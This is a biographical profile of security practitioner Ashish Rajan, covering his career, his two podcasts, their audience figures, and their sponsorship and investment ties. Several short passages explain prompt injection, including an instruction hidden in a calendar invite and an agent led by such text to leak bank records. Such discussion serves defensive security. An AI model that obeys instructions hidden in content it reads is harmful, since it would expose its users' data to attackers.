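# Ashish Rajan: security practitioner, podcast host and commentator on AI security

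## Who is Ashish Rajan, and what security jobs has he held?

Ashish Rajan is a London-based cybersecurity practitioner and podcast host who built most of his career in Melbourne. Security staff know him mainly through the Cloud Security Podcast, which he has hosted since late 2019, and the AI Security Podcast, which he co-hosts with security executive Caleb Sima. He worked in IT and security for about thirteen years before turning to media full-time in 2022. He first worked on controlling who could log in to company systems, and later on moving large companies to the cloud. His last job before the switch was head of security at a recruitment-software firm.

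A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for an organisation's security. The CISO sets the strategy, advises on which risks the business can accept and reports to the board. Cloud security protects data and software that run on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The provider secures the buildings and hardware, while the customer decides which files are public and which staff have administrator rights. Granting such rights is part of a separate discipline, identity and access management (IAM), which covers who or what may use each system and with what permissions. DevSecOps, short for development, security and operations, means building security checks into the writing and release of software, so that they catch flaws while the programmer is still working on the code.

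Rajan's work on AI also involves two newer terms, "AI agent" and "prompt injection". An AI agent is an AI system that answers questions and also takes actions through software tools, such as reading a mailbox, running a program or changing a cloud account's settings. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them as though they came from its user. The more permissions an agent has, the more harm a hidden instruction can do, so IAM matters here too. A recent episode of the Cloud Security Podcast with Jasson Casey, who runs the identity company Beyond Identity, covers prompt injection and tying an agent's identity to a particular device.

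### From a hacked email account to identity work

Rajan traces his interest in security to the time someone compromised his Hotmail account and he wanted to learn how to prevent it. He told the story to Guy Podjarny, the founder of the security company Snyk, in The Secure Developer's *Being a Cybersecurity Influencer and Finding Security Champions*, an interview from April 2021. He went to university to find the answer, but said that even after his studies he was nowhere near able to keep a Hotmail account safe. The fullest dated record of his education and career is Stackforce's *Ashish Rajan*, a recruitment site's copy of a career profile written partly in his own voice. It lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Cochin University of Science and Technology in India (2003 to 2007) and a master's in information security from RMIT University in Melbourne (2008 to 2010).

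By his own account, his first job was in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points. He hated the first month, because films had led him to expect a tool that could break into NASA in five seconds, but the work involved hours of reading manuals. He moved to identity and access management (IAM), which put him on the "blue team", the industry's name for defenders. In *Traditional Security is Dead!*, his slides for a talk in New York, Rajan (2018) summarized the move as "Offensive turned Defensive".

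The profile lists no job as a penetration tester. Its early entries are consultant at SOS Online Backup (January 2009 to June 2010), analyst at RMIT for a few months in 2010, and analyst at PageUp (September 2010 to November 2011), where he later ran security. Any of these jobs could have included the unhappy month. From November 2011 to October 2014 he was a services consultant in IT security at CA Technologies, an American business-software company whose many products included identity products. The couple of years of identity work he described to Podjarny fit best there, although he named no employer. In the second half of 2014 he also tutored RMIT students in computer forensics, the recovery of evidence from machines.

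### Versent and the move to cloud

The next five years of the profile look strange at first sight, because one job runs alongside four others.

| Dates | Organisation | Title in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 – Feb 2020 | Versent, a technology consultancy | Technical Director (Cloud Security & Identity) |
| Oct 2014 – Oct 2015 | NBN, Australia's national broadband network | Identity and Access Management |
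| Jan 2016 – Jan 2017 | Transurban, a toll-road operator | Cloud Security Architect |
| Oct 2017 – Oct 2018 | Telstra, a telecoms company | Enterprise Cloud Security Architect |
| Nov 2018 – Jan 2020 | ANZ, a bank | Cloud Identity & Access Management Principal |

Taken literally, the dates give Rajan two employers at once for about four of the five years. Consulting placements would explain the overlap, and his own slides support that reading. In September 2018, during the dates of the Telstra entry, he introduced himself in New York as helping to "bridge Security and DevOps for large enterprises through Versent". A colleague wrote in Versent's *Three talks, three security conferences on three continents in ten days* of doing security work for the firm's customers. Rajan also told Podjarny that his team had handled identity and cloud migration for big companies, including banks and telecoms.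 He did not name the four organisations in the table as clients in his slides or to Podjarny, so the link is only a strong inference.

In *Convincing security to let you deploy in AWS*, Rajan (2017) gave his title at Versent as Security Architect, but the profile lists him as Technical Director for the whole period. The profile probably shows only his last title there. Versent is also very likely the unnamed Melbourne startup mentioned in the 2021 interview, which grew from 10 people to about 300, including about 20 in security, while he helped build its security practice. The 2017 slides put Versent seventh on a list of Australia's fastest-growing startups.

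During these years his work shifted from identity at NBN to cloud at Transurban. According to the profile, he moved from cloud engineer to cloud security engineer to cloud security architect at Transurban in about a year. His later job title at ANZ combined identity and cloud.

The talks give some idea of what he was telling clients. In 2017, he addressed a Melbourne meetup on the objections that companies' security staff raise against AWS: its systems are public and spread across several locations, existing defences do not work on them, and responsibility is split with the provider. His answers were training, role-based access, and published checklists such as the Center for Internet Security's AWS standard. A year later he spoke about the DevSecOps version of the same change. His slides described servers under the old model as "pets" that engineers maintained by hand and patched slowly,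 and servers under the new model as "cattle" that engineers describe in code, patch automatically, and replace without regret when faulty.

Rajan still emphasised identity in 2021, when he argued to Podjarny that cloud security was shrinking back towards it. His example was serverless computing, in which a customer uploads a small piece of code and the provider runs it, so the customer has no server to patch or scale. The cloud security team is mostly left to control who can reach the function, what they can upload, and who holds the encryption keys. Flaws inside the uploaded code belong to application security, which he expected to stay a separate job through at least 2022. Podjarny was less sure that the two jobs would stay separate, since developers increasingly write the code and the infrastructure settings in the same place.

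### Running security at PageUp

Rajan returned to PageUp in April 2020 as Head of Security and Compliance and stayed until July 2022. The company sells online recruitment software, which handles job applications made through employers' websites. He guessed that it had between 250 and 500 staff, with around a hundred developers who released new code two or three times a day. According to the profile, he wrote the security strategy, kept the product in line with ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and GDPR (the EU's data-protection law), reported to the board, oversaw penetration tests and ran a scheme for outside researchers to report flaws. He also planned security for the company's expansion into Ireland and France.

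A year into the job, Rajan told Podjarny that Melbourne had gone into lockdown about a week before he accepted it, and that he did not meet his boss for eight or nine months. He wondered how colleagues could tell that he was the new head of security and not a scammer on the network. He did not mention to Podjarny that he had worked at the firm before. To build trust, he copied newsreaders, whom people come to trust by seeing them often. He hosted company-wide video calls with more than 150 people and ran sessions for parents whose children shared a work laptop. When he first spoke to colleagues, he asked what they did and avoided talking about security.

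He looked for allies among the developers by posting invitations on the company's chat channels to capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve hacking puzzles. About ten people joined and became his "unofficial security champions", ordinary programmers who already thought about security and could raise it in their own teams. He said he would drop the word "unofficial" once the scheme had money and proper training in secure coding.

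In a job before PageUp, his team had sent developers the raw output of static code analysis, which searches a program's source code for dangerous patterns. Only five of the 30,000 alerts were relevant, and he never heard from those developers again. Because of that failure, he preferred to start at PageUp with software composition analysis, which checks the open-source components inside a program for known flaws. Most teams look after only three or four code repositories, so the results don't scare them. He predicted that static analysis as a separate product would disappear or change beyond recognition, because GitHub and the programs in which developers write code were absorbing it. Podjarny, who was about to launch a static analysis product of his own, agreed that the existing kind was broken. PageUp was already using Snyk's tools by then.

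At the end of the interview, Podjarny asked what Rajan's job would look like in five years. Rajan hoped automation would free heads of security from patching so they could work on machine learning, and he complained that many vendors who advertised AI were selling pattern matching. The AI Security Podcast began two and a half years later.

### Was he a CISO?

Rajan's formal title at PageUp was not Chief Information Security Officer (CISO). The profile describes him as "identifying as the Chief Information Security Officer", which presumably means he did the job without the title. He set security strategy, led the security function and reported to the board, which is a CISO's work, and the difference in title matters little at a company of a few hundred people. It was therefore fair for him to tell interviewers in 2022 that he had left a CISO job.

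Rajan's job at PageUp lasted two years and three months, but promotional texts have overstated his time as a CISO. Shilpi Bhattacharjee (2022), who founded the podcast with him, credited him in *The Cloud Security Podcast is now powered by Snyk!* with seven years of cloud security leadership "as a CISO". Seven years before that announcement, he was doing identity work at NBN. Five months later, Yoshimura (2022), in *Cloud Security Podcast awarded SANS Podcast of the Year*, more carefully described seven years in leadership roles and a current job as CISO, but seemed to date that job back to the podcast's launch in November 2019, when Rajan was at ANZ.

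SANS Institute's *Ashish Rajan*, the training company's page on him as an instructor, is out of date and still places him at PageUp, which he left years ago. BSidesSF, a San Francisco security conference, described him in 2025 as "a CISO" without naming an employer. The profile lists him as CISO at a company called Kaizenteq from January 2023, so the title was current in 2025.

### Snyk, and how many years of experience

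Rajan left PageUp the same month Snyk began backing his podcast. In *Security for Speed and Scale with Ashish Rajan*, a late 2022 interview on Screaming in the Cloud, he told host Corey Quinn that "an incident" had inspired his move into full-time media, but did not say what it was. He became Principal Cloud Security Advocate at Snyk, which sells tools that help developers find security flaws in their own software. Technology companies pay advocates to speak, write and teach about a subject, whereas a head of security protects the company's own systems.

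The Stackforce profile omits the job, but he almost certainly held it. Cloud Ace's *Ashish Rajan* (2022), from a podcast run by SANS, gives the same title, as does Redgate's *Most influential in the database community 2022*. Snyk's *Ashish Rajan*, the company's page of his blog posts, has entries from July to December 2022, including reports from the Black Hat and Defcon security conferences and Amazon's annual cloud conference. Cloud Security Podcast's *So Now You Know!* (2022) announced a one-year partnership, which suggests that the job ended around the middle of 2023, though no leaving date is on record. He may leave it out of his list of employers because he regards the arrangement as sponsorship of the show, though the biography that accompanied the Quinn interview said he worked at Snyk.

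Snyk paid for that episode, and Rajan's remarks in it suit a company that sells to developers. They also match what he had done at PageUp. He told Quinn that security people used to behave like police officers at a crime scene and had to unlearn it. He compared security to the brakes on a car, which allow the driver to go faster. A company might make one firm rule that all data must be encrypted in storage and in transit, and let any project that meets it go ahead.

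He was more cautious about careers. He thought cloud computing had opened the profession to newcomers, because decades of older experience did not teach anyone the new services. But he called it misinformation that a person with no background in IT could collect cloud providers' certificates and do well. He said such a person would know the name of every AWS service but struggle to design an application for a ten-person team that hoped to grow to the size of Facebook. He does not hold the CISSP, the profession's best-known general certificate, and a year earlier he had complained to Podjarny about employers who require it of junior analysts.

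Rajan's biographies differ on how many years of experience he has. The one published with the Quinn interview gives "13+", which is correct for 2022 if the count begins with SOS Online Backup in January 2009. Bhattacharjee and Yoshimura both wrote "over 15" that same year, which would put the start in 2007 at the latest, the year he finished his first degree and well before any job in the profile. IANS's *Ashish Rajan* (2024), from a research and advisory firm where he is on the faculty, gave "over 13 years" in November 2024, when the count from January 2009 was nearly 16. The Stackforce copy, which dates from about March 2026, gives 17 years and two months. That total covers his whole working life in IT, including the backup company and the analyst posts. His jobs with security or identity in the title start with CA Technologies in November 2011.

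## How did the Cloud Security Podcast and his training courses develop?

Rajan was organising events for security people two years before he had a podcast. In October 2017 he founded a meetup called DevSecOps Melbourne, which Stackforce lists him as running until January 2023. Stackforce lists a second group, Cybersecurity for Startups, twice, once from January 2018 to July 2022 and once from October 2018 to January 2020. The latter entry is under Meetup, a website for advertising such events, so it may cover only the group's time on that site. Hacker Valley's *A Masterclass on Being Yourself with Ashish Rajan*, an interview from his time at PageUp, says he also led the Melbourne chapter of OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on secure software.

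His first regular show was That Security Podcast, which he co-presented in Melbourne from June 2019 until he left that November, the month his own podcast began.

### A spare room, an iPhone and a laptop

The Cloud Security Podcast's first episode came out on 29 November 2019, according to Yoshimura, though the profile gives December. Rajan told The Secure Developer that he was stuck at home because of COVID, looked for something to listen to about cloud security, found nothing and decided to make it himself. The dates don't quite fit, since Melbourne's first lockdown began about four months after the first episode. It is more likely that he started the podcast as a side project in late 2019 and that the lockdown gave him the time and audience to keep it going.

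Shilpi Bhattacharjee started the podcast with Rajan and produced it. She managed business risk in heavily regulated industries, and both kept their full-time jobs for the first two and a half years. Bhattacharjee recalled that their equipment was an iPhone camera and a laptop in a spare room. She sometimes came on air too, and was the guest in Cloud Security Podcast's *AWS Reinvent 2022* (2022), where she went through the security products Amazon had announced at its annual cloud conference.

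For years Rajan published the interviews as "Virtual Coffee with Ashish". He talked to one guest a week on a live video stream while viewers typed in questions, and the recording became the podcast episode. In a typical 49-minute episode from October 2021, he and Om Moolchandani of the security company Accurics discussed cloud-native application protection platforms, which combine several tools for checking cloud systems in one product. Rajan did some of the streams from the streets of Melbourne, and he told Hacker Valley that they made him a recognisable figure. He dressed up for them to change how people pictured someone in cybersecurity. Interviews usually end with "fun questions" about hobbies and food, and by April 2026 he was also having guests taste kangaroo jerky.

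The early episodes covered problems his guests were struggling with. In 2020 many of them were still planning their move to the cloud. Companies had been making that move for seven or eight years, so this surprised him until he noticed that many of the guests came from the US defence department and other government bodies. A year later he was getting so many questions about Kubernetes, software for running and scaling applications across large numbers of machines, that he planned to spend all of May 2021 on it. Listeners also asked how to get a job as a cloud security engineer, which he later tried to answer with a course.

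Snyk's backing from July 2022 let the pair work on the show full-time. They added Cloud Security Originals, a series of explainers, and Cloud Security Villains, a comic-book project with its own merchandise that they launched around Amazon's conference that year. Bhattacharjee put the episode count at "200+" in July 2022, but Yoshimura put it at "over 165" five months later. A weekly show that began in November 2019 would have reached about 160 by then, so the lower count is more plausible. The higher one may include streams that never became podcast episodes.

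### What "unbiased" means here

The Cloud Security Podcast has always promoted itself as independent. A spring 2024 listing describes the show as honest because Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not own it. Rajan explained the reasoning to Screaming in the Cloud in 2022. He argued that each provider teaches its own services well, but none has all the answers on security, and customers often have to look elsewhere. He thought there was too little teaching from people with no cloud service to sell.

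The claim is accurate about ownership, though Rajan does have a tie to one of the three companies, Amazon. He has been an AWS Community Builder for security and identity since January 2020, as part of a programme that recognises and supports people who make educational material about Amazon's services. SANS's instructor page also lists the AWS Ambassador programme, which his own profile doesn't mention. Neither programme gives Amazon any say over the podcast.

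The claim also doesn't cover companies that sell security products, which are the ones that have paid for the show. Quinn asked Rajan how he kept creative control while working for such a company. Rajan replied that Snyk had never asked for changes to any content, and that he had chosen it because he expected cloud security and DevSecOps to merge one day. The partnership was then only a few months old, and Snyk was also paying for the interview.

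Listeners can easily confuse the show with the Cloud Security Podcast by Google, which came later and has no connection with Rajan. Its hosts, Chuvakin and Peacock, both work for Google Cloud. In *New Cloud Security Podcast by Google is here*, they promised listeners news of what Google was doing to protect customers' data. Their first guest was a Google product manager. The Twitter names are also similar, with Rajan's show using @CloudSecPod and Google's using @CloudSecPodcast. In his profile, Rajan recommends the newer podcasts to anyone who wants to know how a particular provider handles security.

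### How large is the audience?

Rajan and his partners have published at least six audience figures, and they measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 40,000 downloads | April 2021 | Audio downloads since the launch |
| Over 180,000 downloads | 2022 | Audio downloads in one year |
| Over 275,000 views | 2022 | Video views on sites such as YouTube and LinkedIn, in one year |
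| "Over 150 people" | Listings from 2024 and 2025 | Viewers watching a stream live |
| About 15,000 impressions per episode | Profile, copied about March 2026 | Times a site displayed the episode to someone |
| "Over 150K people" | Listing from April 2026 | Unclear |

The download figures are the most useful for tracking the podcast's growth. It had 40,000 downloads by April 2021, an average of roughly 2,400 a month, and averaged about 15,000 a month in 2022. It released some fifty new episodes in 2022 and averaged about 3,600 downloads and 5,500 video views for each one, counting plays of older episodes. That is a solid audience for a weekly programme on a narrow professional subject.

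Impressions are a weaker measure than downloads because sites generally count one whenever a post or thumbnail appears on a screen, even if nobody presses play. Fifteen thousand impressions an episode could easily mean only a few thousand plays.

The older description of the Cloud Security Podcast has more than 150 people "watching and asking questions" during a live stream. In the April 2026 listing, the interviews stream every week "with over 150K people tuning in", with no period given and no mention of questions. The new figure is probably a total over many episodes, or a count of followers across several sites, rather than a thousandfold increase in the live audience. If 150,000 people watched each episode, the audience would be ten times the number of impressions in Rajan's profile, which can't be right unless the profile is badly out of date.

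The show's chart positions are also uncertain. Yoshimura ranked it number 71 among technology podcasts in the United States and 63 in Britain for 2022, and Rajan told Quinn that it was in the top 100. According to the profile, it holds a continuing place in Apple's top 10 for technology in both countries and in Australia. Charts change daily, so the show may have reached the top 10 at some point, but the 2022 rankings do not support a regular place there.

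Snyk also announced that the show had won the SANS award for podcast of the year. According to SANS Institute, that category had two winners in 2022. Rajan and Bhattacharjee won the community award, and Andy Ellis won the committee's award for another cloud security show, Cloud Security Reinvented. Rajan was already teaching for SANS by then, but a community award is at least some evidence that listeners liked the programme.

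### From cloud to AI

The podcast first covered AI as a tool for programmers. In spring 2024, two of six consecutive episodes were about GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a developer types. One guest was Michael Hanley, GitHub's head of security, whose engineers had used Copilot for more than three years.

In July 2024 the show was treating AI as one more thing to configure properly. On 4 July it released a 23-minute episode called "What is AI-SPM?", about AI security posture management, which extends the cloud posture management its listeners already knew. Cloud posture management tools scan a company's rented systems for dangerous settings, such as a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open. AI-SPM tools look for the models and training data in a company's cloud accounts and check who can reach them.

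By May 2025 the Cloud Security Podcast was covering broader questions. At the BSidesSF conference, Rajan recorded a discussion between Jackie Bow of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Kane Narraway of the design-software company Canva. The podcast framed it as a choice between slaying a dragon and training it. Narraway argued for slaying it. He talked about the new layers of risk that AI adds and the trouble it causes for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. Bow wanted to use AI to detect and respond to attacks, and thought that even its hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up, could be used creatively. They also discussed whether vibe coding, or building software by describing it to an AI, would open security work to more people or leave professionals with weaker skills.

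A more practical episode, Cloud Security Podcast's *How to secure your AI Agents* (2025), from 9 December, features Yash Kosaraju, security chief of Sendbird. He described what changed for his team as the company moved from selling a chat component for other firms' apps to supplying AI agents. Sendbird's agents can alter things inside a customer's systems, so the connection between the agents and those systems needs protection. Kosaraju was sceptical of "zero trust", the popular doctrine that a system should verify every request wherever it comes from. He preferred several layers of checks on the device, the browser and the user's identity, on the assumption that some of them will fail. He also asked whether a wrong answer from an AI counts as a security incident, a question that older incident plans don't cover. He bought business versions of AI tools for his own staff because he thought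 that worked better than blocking them.

The podcast's focus shifted towards AI. The term appears in the titles of three of the nine episodes up to late May 2025, and in six of the eight from February to April 2026. By then the show's description also mentioned teaching security "for AI systems". On 20 February 2026 one guest, Toni de la Fuente, creator of the cloud-checking tool Prowler, argued that protecting AI takes a different approach from protecting ordinary cloud systems. When a company rents a model through a service such as Amazon's Bedrock, it is less clear which parts the provider secures. He also warned against connecting the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking AI models to outside tools and data, directly to a database.

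The guests changed too. Yoshimura's selection of eleven popular episodes from 2022 includes six with people who secured or designed systems at companies such as Slack, Square and Goldman Sachs. All eight guests in the 2026 list work for companies that sell security products, and some of those companies sponsored the episodes. The lists are not strictly comparable, because Yoshimura picked favourites and the 2026 list is the latest run of episodes. Kosaraju, a guest two months earlier, was a practitioner like those in the 2022 selection. Still, listeners in early 2026 heard mostly from people at security vendors, and the promise of independence from Amazon, Microsoft and Google does not cover those companies.

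### The courses he founded

Rajan founded Cloud Security Academy while still at PageUp. Its course, Cloud Security Foundations, was for people moving into cloud security from other IT jobs and assumed they already understood networking and access control. That fits the doubts he expressed to Quinn about newcomers with no IT background.

Nandesh Guru, who evaluated the course and wrote a testimonial for it, gives the fullest account of the syllabus. The course began with cloud fundamentals, then covered protecting workloads, encryption, identity and access management, publicly exposed data, using several clouds at once, and compliance, and ended with case studies. Students also got exercises, group feedback sessions, access to a Discord community and a certificate if they passed an exam. They had lifetime access but could not get refunds, and those who could not afford the fee could apply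 for help under a "Young Guns" scheme. The course page lists no price or dates, and its two enthusiastic testimonials don't show how many people took the course or found work afterwards.

Much less is known about the Cloud Security Bootcamp, whose syllabus, price, starting date and student numbers are undocumented. The podcast's show notes linked to it in spring 2024 and still did on 27 May 2025, but the link was gone by the Sendbird episode that December and is also missing from the 2026 notes. This suggests that Rajan had stopped promoting the Bootcamp by the end of 2025, and it may well have closed. His profile lists a five-month co-presenting job but not the Bootcamp. The Bootcamp may have been the Academy under a new name, since both taught the same subject and came from the same people, but nothing on record connects them.

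### Teaching for others

His work for established training companies is better documented. He has taught at SANS since September 2021 and is an associate instructor there. He and Jason Lam teach a management course, MGT520, Leading Cloud Security Design and Implementation. His public talks for SANS cover similar topics: how to draw up a cloud security plan, build up threat detection and prepare for incidents. A 2022 talk ended with stories, some of them painful, about what not to do in the cloud.

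Rajan joined the faculty of IANS in March 2022. The faculty work more like consultants than classroom teachers, helping the firm's clients with particular problems. He helps with those that come up when a company builds its products in the public cloud.

He also presents a video course for security chiefs and cloud directors who are starting from scratch. *Building a Cloud Security Program*, a listing on the University of Miami's careers site, describes the course as practical advice on the "big rocks" to put in place first. The listing does not name the publisher, and the university seems only to be sharing the course with its students.

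## How does the AI Security Podcast work, and who pays for it?

Rajan and Caleb Sima's AI Security Podcast covers how to protect AI systems and how to use AI to defend other systems. According to its trailer in late 2023, the show would cover AI security without scaremongering and release a new episode every two weeks. *AI CyberSecurity Podcast*, a listing from the podcast analytics service Pod Engine, dates the first release to 9 October 2023. Rajan's profile gives November, so the October item may be the trailer. The show had reached 63 episodes by 7 October 2026, an average of one every two and a half weeks, fairly close to the promised pace.

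The hosts first called it the AI Cybersecurity Podcast and renamed it in 2025, probably around the middle of the year. In late June they were sending listeners to a website under the new name, but on 7 August the Cloud Security Podcast was still recommending its "sister podcast" under the old one, according to the episode notes collected in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of ashish rajan*. By the season finale in December the hosts were using the new name, though Pod Engine still uses the old one.

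The show's slogan is "the #1 source for AI Security insights". Rephonic's *AI Security Podcast*, another analytics listing, ranked it 246th among technology podcasts on Apple's American chart in early 2026. Pod Engine counted nearly 1.4 million YouTube views by September 2025, when the show had about 35 episodes. That would average about 40,000 views per episode, which is high for a show with nine ratings on Apple in the United States, so the total may well include short clips.

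### Two formats

The show's page, *AI Security Podcast*, has notes for the 50 episodes from 23 February 2024 to 26 June 2026. Rajan and Sima talk without a guest in 20 of them and have at least one guest in the other 30. The episodes last between 28 and 85 minutes.

In episodes without a guest, the hosts often discuss a document or a piece of news. In August 2024 they discussed a Google DeepMind study of more than 200 cases of people misusing generative AI, and compared their own reading with summaries by ChatGPT and Claude. In October 2025 they went through ten case studies from Anthropic's report on how criminals use its models. Other episodes are recaps of security conferences, annual predictions, or demonstrations. In February 2026 Sima showed Rajan Pepper, an AI assistant he had built over a holiday weekend to handle his email and meetings.

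Both hosts usually do the interviews, but Rajan sometimes does them alone. He recorded one in Munich with Igor Andriushchenko, head of security at Lovable, whose product lets people build software without writing code. Another, from July 2025, is a repeat of the Cloud Security Podcast's dragon debate between Jackie Bow and Kane Narraway.

### Caleb Sima

*AI Beyond the Hype*, an interview on the security company Protect AI's MLSecOps Podcast, outlines Sima's more than 25 years in security. He co-founded two security startups, which HP and Lookout bought, and was chief security officer at Robinhood, the share-trading app. He chairs the AI Safety Initiative of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance.

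He also runs WhiteRabbit, a cybersecurity venture studio (a firm that helps create new companies). The podcast's notes call it his venture fund, and Relyance AI's *Hacking next gen data threats* (2025) billed him as "Builder at White Rabbit". Any of these roles would give him a professional interest in young security companies, whose prospects he often discusses on air. None of these descriptions names a company that WhiteRabbit has backed, so listeners cannot compare his interests with the guest list as easily as they can compare Rajan's.

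### The guests

The guest list is strong for a specialist show. Vijay Bolina, then security chief of Google DeepMind, appeared alone in October 2024. He returned two weeks later for a panel with Jason Clinton, his counterpart at Anthropic, and Kristy Hornland of the accounting firm KPMG. The panel discussed insecure code written by AI, models that communicate with other models, and the risk a company takes on when its suppliers use AI.

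Phil Venables, who had recently been Google Cloud's security chief, appeared on the podcast in June 2025. He divided a CISO's work on AI into three parts: the risks in building software, controlling data, and the risks in running the system day to day. He advised smaller organisations to rely on the big platforms.

Michael Brown of the security firm Trail of Bits explained in November 2025 how his team came second in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Entrants built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Brown, who calls himself an AI sceptic, was surprised by how good the models' repairs were. But he thought the engineering around the models had decided the result, because every team could use similar models.

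Elie Bursztein, a Google researcher who co-wrote the company's Secure AI Framework, gave one of the more concrete interviews in April 2026. He described a prompt injection hidden in a Google Calendar invitation, which works without the victim clicking on anything. He suggested treating an agent like a contractor and giving it a written mandate that other software can check. The order in which an agent uses its tools also matters, so one that has just read someone's bank records should not then browse the open web, where a hidden instruction could get it to pass them on. Bursztein lists the interview on his website's podcasts page, next to three appearances on Google's similarly named cloud show.

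Nine of the 15 episodes from the first half of 2026 had guests, and five of those nine episodes featured executives from companies that sell security products. That is a better balance than on the Cloud Security Podcast in the same period, but still a lot of vendors for a show billed as discussion "without the marketing noise".

### Kaizenteq and TechRiot

Two companies connected with Rajan have published the show. Kaizenteq was the publisher in the 2024 listing *AI CyberSecurity Podcast* and still was in Apple's listing from about February 2026, *AI Security Podcast*. The show's page and Pod Engine now list TechRiot.io as the publisher.

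Reinvent Security's podcast interview *Data Sovereignty Will Define the Future of Cloud Security and Compliance* introduces Rajan as the founder of Kaizenteq. His profile lists him as Kaizenteq's CISO since January 2023, so he holds that post at his own company. The profile describes the job mostly as advising large, regulated organisations, including assessing risks and helping them choose vendors. Kaizenteq also supplied the contact details for the Cloud Security Podcast.

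Rajan co-founded TechRiot in July 2023. Stackforce describes TechRiot's services in almost the same words as Kaizenteq's, so they may be two names for one business, or TechRiot may have taken over from Kaizenteq. TechRiot also offers leadership training, a model for judging how mature a company's AI security is, and members-only events. Rajan writes that its members include Fortune 500 and FTSE 100 companies, but he doesn't name any.

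Under "Brand & Collaboration" on his profile, he also invites AI, security and cloud vendors to work with him on podcast recordings, reviews of their reports, panels, workshops and webinars. He gives no prices, but this is presumably paid work. Since September 2025 he has sat on the advisory board for the AI security summit at Black Hat Europe, a large security conference. Such boards usually help choose topics and speakers.

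Rajan advises companies on which security products to buy while also working with the companies that make them. Many industry analysts do both, and they can do so honestly. But a TechRiot client would want to know whether a shortlisted product came from a sponsor of his podcasts or a company he part-owns. The profile includes no rule for handling such cases.

### Sponsors and investments

Only one of the 50 sets of notes credits a sponsor. The notes for the 4 June 2026 episode with Graham Neray end by thanking Oso for sponsoring it. Neray is chief executive of Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, and the notes do not make clear whether his appearance was part of the deal.

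The subject was the problem that Oso sells products to solve. Neray discussed whether an agent should borrow the permissions of the person using it or have its own account. Borrowed permissions are risky because most staff can reach far more than they need, and an agent works much faster than a person but lacks human judgement. A simple ban on destructive actions doesn't work either, since an agent sometimes has to delete things to do its job. Neray wanted detailed rules about particular data, enforced from outside the AI product. The argument is reasonable, and listeners can take its source into account because of the credit.

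The Cloud Security Podcast has made similar arrangements. In June 2025 the startup Maze sponsored an episode with its chief executive, Harry Wetherald, and in August Dropzone AI sponsored one with its founder, Edward Wu. The episode notes credited both companies. Wu also appeared on the AI Security Podcast in March 2024 and April 2026.

Rajan's investments are harder for a listener to see. His profile lists three, without amounts:

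- NightVision, as a seed investor, from June 2022
- InstaSecure, from July 2023
- Tessl, as a seed investor, from May 2024

Seed investors fund a company at its earliest stage, when it may have little more than a plan. Tessl, which works on AI-assisted software development, appears in the notes for the 50 episodes, but NightVision and InstaSecure do not. Guy Podjarny founded both Tessl and Snyk, Rajan's former employer, and interviewed Rajan on The Secure Developer in 2021.

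| Episode | Guest | Commercial tie | Disclosed in the notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2024 | Guy Podjarny, Tessl | Rajan's investment in Tessl, listed from May 2024 | No |
| 12 June 2025 | Guy Podjarny, Tessl | The same investment | No |
| 15 April 2026 | Edward Wu, Dropzone AI | Dropzone's sponsorship of the Cloud Security Podcast in August 2025 | No |
| 4 June 2026 | Graham Neray, Oso | Oso's sponsorship of the episode | Yes |

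Podjarny first appeared less than three months after the investment's listed date. The notes describe him as Tessl's founder and chief executive and recommend his new podcast, The AI Native Dev, which he hosts with Simon Maple. That November, Rajan gave a talk with Maple and Liran Tal on the security risks of AI in programming, which is listed on AI Native DevCon's event page.

In the second episode Podjarny discussed vibe coding and "slopsquatting". A language model sometimes recommends a software library that does not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under that name for the next programmer who follows the same advice. He also argued that code may become disposable, while clear requirements and thorough tests grow more important. That argument is directly relevant to Tessl's market, and the notes link to the company among the resources.

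Rajan may have mentioned the investment in either recording. He has not hidden it. His profile lists it, and BSidesSF described him in 2025 as an "early stage investor" without naming companies. Podjarny was also an obvious guest for a show about AI and code, regardless of who had invested in Tessl. The overlap is not evidence that the investment got Podjarny invited or softened the questions. Still, a sentence disclosing the investment in the notes would have been easy to add, and most listeners don't read a host's career profile before listening.

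Wu's case is weaker because the sponsorship was of a different show, eight months earlier, and many broadcasters would not mention it. The notes for an April 2024 interview with Ely Kahn of SentinelOne end with a link inviting listeners to discover the company's Purple AI product, with no indication of whether SentinelOne paid for it.

### Criticising vendors

The hosts still criticize the industry bluntly. On 18 March 2026, just before the RSA Conference, a large security trade show in San Francisco, they released an episode on what CISOs should ask vendors there. According to its notes, 70% of "AI agent security" vendors "can't even define what an agent is".

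The notes give no evidence for the figure, and they don't say how many vendors were asked or which definition the vendors were supposed to know. One of the four links goes to the Zero Day Clock, which tracks how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws, but that supports a different claim. The 70% is probably a rough impression from two people who hear many sales pitches. Even the results of a proper survey would depend heavily on the definition, and the hosts had spent part of a May 2025 episode trying to distinguish agents from ordinary automation.

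Their practical advice is more useful than the number. They thought buyers should first ask a vendor whether its product has an API, an interface through which the customer's own software can use the product's data and functions. A company with good access can build its own AI tools on top of what it buys. They were less impressed by vendors that offered only a connection through the Model Context Protocol. They also suggested buying from two or three large platforms and building more in-house. That advice is unlikely to please the small startups that might sponsor a podcast, but it could suit TechRiot, because buyers who distrust vendors have more reason to pay for independent advice.

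The 15 April episode, "Are AI Security Startups Faking It?", went further. Rajan and Sima recorded it before an audience at an event for startup founders during the RSA Conference. By then, more than 70 startups were offering an AI analyst or "threat hunter" for the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors alerts and responds to attacks. According to the episode notes, many AI startups are "cheating" by hiding human analysts behind their software, but the notes contain no company names or proof.

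The two panellists were Wu and Lou Manousos, who runs a startup called Ent AI. Dropzone sells AI agents that investigate alerts, so Wu was helping buyers judge his own competitors. But he knows the technology, and the discussion produced sensible tests. Buyers should check that an agent gives consistent results, because one that is right 80% of the time can still mislead them. They should also check that the product is more than a thin layer over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Finally, they should ask for examples of paying customers who use it in their real systems, since a logo on a website may belong to a friendly company that is only helping with the design.

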